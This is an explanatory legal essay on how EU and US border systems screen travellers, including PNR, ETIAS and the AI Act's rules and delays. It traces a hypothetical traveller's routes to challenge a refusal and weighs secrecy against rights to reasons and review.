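For flights within the EU, a state may collect every passenger's data only if it faces a "genuine and present or foreseeable terrorist threat", according to the CJEU's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022). Otherwise it must select particular routes or airports. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the ruling, says officials may compare bookings only with databases of people or objects sought or under alert. They cannot add a data broker's files, as American officers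 can. Breyer, in *Court ruling on passenger data*, welcomed a six-month limit on keeping most passengers' data. The directive had allowed five years, which now applies only to passengers whom objective evidence links to terrorism or serious crime.

The CJEU also barred self-learning systems from changing the risk criteria, because the directive requires those criteria to be "pre-determined". The ban covers machine learning "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process", including the weight of each criterion. The judges were also worried that if nobody can work out why a program flagged a passenger, an officer cannot review the hit properly and the passenger cannot contest it in court.

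These two reasons apply to slightly different sets of systems. If engineers train a neural network on old bookings and freeze it before installing it, its criteria no longer change, but an officer may still not know why it flagged Anna Novak. Breyer reads the judgment as banning all black-box scoring, which fits the worry about opacity better than it fits the word "pre-determined". The CJEU did not settle whether its judgment bans a frozen but opaque model.

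It also did not set an error rate at which a system becomes unlawful. The judges knew that human reviewers had cleared most of the people flagged, and responded by insisting on careful review. They did not explain how a court without technical staff should examine a screening program. Because they were interpreting a law about crime, they did not decide how governments may score people for immigration risk.

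Governments have been slow to adapt. Later in 2022, members of the European Parliament complained that some were trying to get round the judgment, and the Commission assured them that states wanted to comply. The Belgian Constitutional Court (2023) annulled a provision that let the intelligence services use PNR for their general monitoring work. It also noted that the CJEU seemed to rule out using PNR against illegal immigration, which the Belgian court had approved in 2019. It could not reopen that final decision, so it told the legislature to change the law.

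### Purpose limitation and the ETIAS case

Under the principle of purpose limitation, an organisation must specify why it collects personal data and may not use the data for an incompatible purpose. A hotel that takes Anna's passport number for its guest register cannot use it to check her credit. PNR screening has a fairly narrow purpose, but ETIAS serves security, immigration control and public health. The Ligue has also challenged this combination of purposes.

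The Ligue des droits humains also sued over the March 2024 law that set up Belgium's ETIAS National Unit. The Belgian Constitutional Court's *Arrêt n° 162/2025* (2025) rejected several of its complaints, finding, for example, that the law was clear enough about which databases officials may consult. But the judges had doubts about the term "security risk", which the Belgian law takes from the ETIAS regulation. The regulation defines it as a risk of a threat to "public policy, internal security or international relations". Only the CJEU can declare an EU law invalid, so the Belgian judges referred the question to it. The Official Journal's *Case C-846/25, Ligue des droits humains* (2026) records that the request arrived on 17 December 2025. The case is still pending.

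The Ligue argues that the definition is too vague to tell travellers how officials will use their answers, because it isn't limited to terrorism and serious crime. A campaigner who wants to protest peacefully against a visiting president might count as a threat to "international relations". The Ligue also says that combining security with border management treats migration as a crime.

The Belgian government mainly replied that the complaint concerned EU law and was outside the Constitutional Court's powers. The judges offered a stronger defence, pointing out that the Commission has to specify the risks before anyone writes an indicator, so officials do not have unlimited discretion. They also noted that the European Court of Human Rights accepts less precise laws where national security is concerned. Governments could add that border guards have long used almost the same formula to decide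 whom to admit.

This defence works better for the screening rules than for refusals. The Commission's specification limits which indicators Frontex can write, but an official assessing a hit from Europol's data could apparently still refuse Anna under the broad definition. The CJEU might solve this as it did in 2022, by upholding the law but interpreting it narrowly.

The case is also narrow. eucrim's *Case C-846/25* lists complaints about excessive data collection and AI screening, but the Belgian judges referred only the question about the definition of security risk. Even if the Ligue wins, the rules used to identify likely overstayers could remain.

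### What the AI Act bans and what it delays

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and imposes duties on others that it classes as high-risk. One ban covers using only a person's profile or personality traits to predict that they will commit a crime. An AI system that marked Anna as a likely terrorist because of her age, nationality and job would come very close to the banned practice. A prediction that she will overstay usually falls outside the ban because it concerns immigration rules, although some countries also make illegal stay a crime. Another ban restricts live face recognition by police in public places, but the act's preamble says that border control areas do not count as public.

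Most other uses in migration are high-risk. They include lie detectors, tools for examining visa and asylum applications, and systems that identify people at borders or assess whether a traveller poses a security, health or irregular migration risk. Checking travel documents is exempt. Authorities that use high-risk systems will have to keep logs, arrange human oversight, assess the effects on fundamental rights and tell people that a system is helping to decide about them. A person refused on the basis of a system's output will also be able to ask what role the system played, unless another law restricts that right.

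Outsiders will learn less about border systems than about most other high-risk AI. The act creates a public register, but systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a closed section that only the Commission and certain supervisory authorities can read. A researcher could not use the register to find out which visa offices score applicants.

Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as migration control, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The stated reason was that technical standards and national supervision were not ready. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the changes took effect on 27 July.

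EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, lists migration among the sensitive areas where people will wait longer for protection. It warns that the delay rewards providers who get their systems into use before the deadline. It also criticises shorter register entries for systems whose makers claim an exemption from the high-risk rules. That change makes little difference to what the public can learn about border control, because it could not have read those entries anyway.

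The EU's own databases have a separate and longer exemption. It covers AI components of the systems in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex X*, a list that includes the Schengen Information System, the EES and ETIAS. The Omnibus changed the neighbouring paragraphs but left this exemption alone, which produces an odd set of deadlines:

| AI system | Put into service | Deadline for compliance |
|---|---|---|
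| Component of a large EU database | Before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |
| Component of a large EU database | 2 August to 1 December 2027 | Apparently 2 August 2030 |
| National visa or border tool | Before 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2030, or earlier if its design changes significantly |
| Any of these | From 2 December 2027 | Immediately |

An AI component added to ETIAS in January 2028 would therefore have to meet the high-risk rules sooner than one added in July 2027. The outright bans apply throughout.

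Even after 2030, the act may not cover the screening rules themselves, because its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Karaiskou and Vavoula (2026), in *Extrajudicial and Judicial Remedies in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, note that none of the laws on the EU databases uses the term "AI". They think AI is more likely to be used in the statistics repository that will supply patterns for the rules. If so, the act might apply to the tool that suggests an indicator but not to the indicator that flags Anna.

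### Anna contests a refusal

Nobody can challenge an ETIAS refusal yet, but the law is detailed enough to show how a challenge would work. Suppose Anna applies in 2028 for a trip to Brussels. A screening rule flags her, and Belgium's Immigration Office refuses her as an illegal immigration risk.

The refusal email uses a standard form. Some of the grounds on it are specific, such as failing to attend an interview, but Anna's is not. The official must also fill in a free-text box with the facts and reasoning, so how much Anna learns depends largely on what the official writes there. Karaiskou and Vavoula fear that the email may not mention profiling, in which case Anna would not know that a profile had influenced the decision. The general information that ETIAS must give the public does not have to mention profiling either.

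In *R.N.N.S. and K.A.* (2020), the CJEU held that refused visa applicants must be told at least the essence of the reasons and which member state objected. The Netherlands had refused visas to an Egyptian man and a Syrian woman because other member states objected, and had told them little more than the general ground for refusal. The ETIAS form partly reflects this ruling, but the form for visa refusals has not been adapted to profiling. According to Karaiskou and Vavoula, four of the visa form's 17 tick-boxes could conceal a match with a risk profile, and officials apparently need not fill in the space for remarks.

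Anna can also ask to see her data by writing to Frontex's Central Unit or the Belgian unit. Whichever receives the request must reply within 30 days. If she finds that she chose the wrong job group, she can have it corrected, but if all her answers are right, she has nothing to correct. The file will normally stay in the system for five years after the refusal.

Very few people have used the equivalent rights for the Visa Information System, with only a few dozen requests for access between September 2011 and December 2015, while the system was still being introduced. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency surveyed about 570 visa applicants, and only 11% said they had learned from the application form how officials would process their data.

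To overturn the refusal, Anna has to go to the Conseil du contentieux des étrangers, the Belgian immigration court. It can annul the decision, but the Immigration Office would then have to decide again. If officials refused to correct her data, she would have to go to the data protection authority or another court. Separate bodies supervise police and intelligence data. If Germany had objected to her trip, only a German court could decide whether the objection was justified. She would have to do all this from Manchester, in a foreign legal system, after she had already missed her holiday.

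The passenger data judgment suggests that the judge should be able to see the screening rule. Before a case reaches court, an authority may keep its exact criteria secret, but it must explain how they work well enough for the person to decide whether to sue. In court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence. The person must be able to as well, except where state security is at stake. Karaiskou and Vavoula want courts to apply this standard to ETIAS and to interpret the exception strictly. A government might then withhold from the person a rule designed to find terrorists, but not one designed to find overstayers.

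A national judge who reads the rule still cannot abolish it, because Frontex's Central Unit is part of an EU agency and national courts cannot declare the acts of EU bodies invalid. The Belgian court could annul Anna's refusal because the official relied too heavily on the hit, but the same rule could go on flagging other opticians. The court could instead refer a question about the indicator to the CJEU. Anna would struggle to go to the CJEU herself, since she would normally have to show that the indicator concerned her individually, and it might cover thousands of people.

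In the Dutch case about the visa tool IOB, the court accepted secrecy because future applicants might otherwise adapt their forms, a broader reason than state security. The Moroccan applicant was still waiting for a ruling three years after her visa was refused.

### Redress in the United States

If the United States refuses Anna's ESTA or repeatedly stops her at the airport, she can apply to the Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP), a single contact point for several agencies. She describes the problem online and sends a copy of her passport. Officials review the records, correct any mistakes they find, and send her a letter.

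The redress programme works best when the software has confused her with someone else. DHS gives her a redress number to include in future bookings, which helps airlines and security staff tell her apart from another Anna Novak on a watchlist. The programme helps much less when she does match a targeting rule. The letter generally will not confirm or deny that she is on a watchlist. Since 2015, American citizens and permanent residents who cannot board because of the No Fly List have been able to learn that they are on it, and sometimes why. Foreign visitors do not have that right.

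Anna has almost no chance of getting a court to review the decision. Congress has barred courts from reviewing whether someone is eligible for an ESTA. Visitors who use the visa waiver programme also give up the right to appeal an officer's decision to refuse them entry, although they can still claim asylum. If she applies for a visa instead, courts rarely review visa refusals either, under a doctrine called consular nonreviewability.

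The case of Luis Asencio-Cordero shows how much this doctrine protects an official's inference from review. Asencio-Cordero, a Salvadoran married to the American lawyer Sandra Muñoz, applied for an immigrant visa. A consular officer refused it in 2015, citing a law that bars people likely to break the law in the United States. The couple sued, and about three years after the refusal the government disclosed that the officer believed Asencio-Cordero belonged to the gang MS-13, partly because of his tattoos. He denied this, and an expert said the tattoos were unrelated to any gang. In *Department of State v. Muñoz* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an American citizen has no constitutional right to have a foreign spouse admitted, so Muñoz could not get the refusal reviewed on that ground.

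No algorithm is known to have contributed to that refusal, but the same doctrine would protect a consul's decision that relied on a risk score. Although a European court may be slow and see only part of the evidence, it can at least require the authority to decide again.

### People who never reach a place where they can claim asylum

A tourist who wins her case too late misses a holiday, but the delay can be much more serious for someone fleeing persecution, because she usually has to reach another country's border before she can claim asylum. Under ETIAS, airlines and ferry and coach companies will have to check passengers' authorisations, so an employee at the departure gate may have to turn her away.

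This problem also affects people who do not need visas. Venezuelans can visit the Schengen area without one, and in 2024 they made more than 70,000 asylum applications in the EU. If officials write an indicator for groups that often stay longer than three months, it may pick out people who intend to ask for protection. The Dutch foreign ministry has already cited later asylum claims to explain why its visa profiles single out Yemenis.

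A database entry can come from the government persecuting the applicant. Karaiskou and Vavoula point out that some states have misused Interpol notices against political opponents and critics abroad. ETIAS will check applications against travel documents linked to such notices. The applicant may then have to prove political persecution to a foreign official within days, while still living under the government she wants to escape.

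The law offers little help to an asylum seeker who is stopped before she reaches the country where she wants protection. The 1951 Refugee Convention defines a refugee as someone outside her own country. In 2004 the House of Lords ruled that British officers at Prague airport had discriminated against Roma, but that turning them back did not breach the convention because they had not left the Czech Republic. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided that EU law did not oblige Belgium to give a Syrian family from Aleppo a visa to come and claim asylum. In 2020 the European Court of Human Rights rejected another Syrian family's case because applying at a Belgian embassy had not brought them under Belgium's jurisdiction.

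ETIAS has one exception, which lets a member state issue an authorisation valid only in its own territory, for humanitarian reasons or because of an international obligation. This could save somebody's life, but the state decides whether to use it. Governments do not want a general right of this kind because anyone could then ask for asylum from abroad, including many people who do not qualify. EU countries reject most asylum claims by Colombians, for example, who can travel without a visa. But those rejections do not show how many of the people stopped at departure would have qualified, because no asylum official hears their claims.

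### What should stay secret?

Governments want to keep the information behind watchlist entries secret, as well as the screening rules. A watchlist entry may come from an informant inside a gang, or from a foreign intelligence service that would stop sharing information if its reports appeared in court. Telling Anna which phone number triggered the hit could warn the suspect who uses it.

Governments also want discretion over whom to admit. A foreigner generally has no right to enter another country, and officials have to act on incomplete information before a trip begins. If 1% of a million applicants appealed and each case took a judge half a day, the courts would need about 25 extra judges working 200 days a year. The EU as a whole could supply them, but a small country that many travellers name as their first stop might not be able to supply its share.

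Protecting a source justifies withholding the source's identity and anything that would reveal it. It does not justify hiding from Anna that a profile influenced her case, or refusing to publish how many people each type of rule flags and how many of them officials clear. A smuggler gains very little from knowing that officials cleared 95% of the people flagged for possible overstaying.

### Bans, explanations and tests

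Digital rights groups have wanted stricter limits than the AI Act provides. A ban on risk profiling by nationality or occupation would remove the hits that travellers find hardest to disprove, but it would not fix a wrong overstay record or a false match with a watchlist. Travellers would still need to be given reasons for those decisions and be able to challenge them in court.

Karaiskou and Vavoula propose that refusal emails give more information. If the hit came from a database, the email should name the database and normally the country that entered the record. If it came from a profile, the email should explain in plain language how the profiling works and what led to the hit, even if it leaves out the exact indicators. It should also set out the facts and law that the official considered. They want visa refusals to include similar information.

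The official's own reasoning would probably help Anna most. She can do very little about "You fit a statistical pattern associated with overstaying", but if the official adds "You gave no evidence that you have a job to return to" to the email, she can send a letter from her employer. The added sentence would not reveal the rule, and the official could have asked for the letter before refusing her.

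Individual appeals cannot show whether a rule treats whole groups unfairly, so an independent body also has to examine the results. The European Data Protection Supervisor already oversees Frontex's use of personal data and could compare indicators with outcomes without publishing either. The AI Act's fundamental rights assessments may help national authorities do the same. EDRi warns that officials might reuse a data protection assessment for this purpose. Such an assessment could find that the data are accurate and secure but miss that an indicator flags mainly Black travellers.

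The Digital Omnibus removes part of the legal obstacle to testing for that kind of discrimination. It lets more organisations use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias in AI, if they have no adequate alternative and follow strict safeguards. Its preamble gives risk-scoring tools for public permits as an example. EDRi fears that the change will make it normal to put sensitive data into AI systems. The new power covers only AI, so anyone testing an indicator written by people may still need permission under another law.
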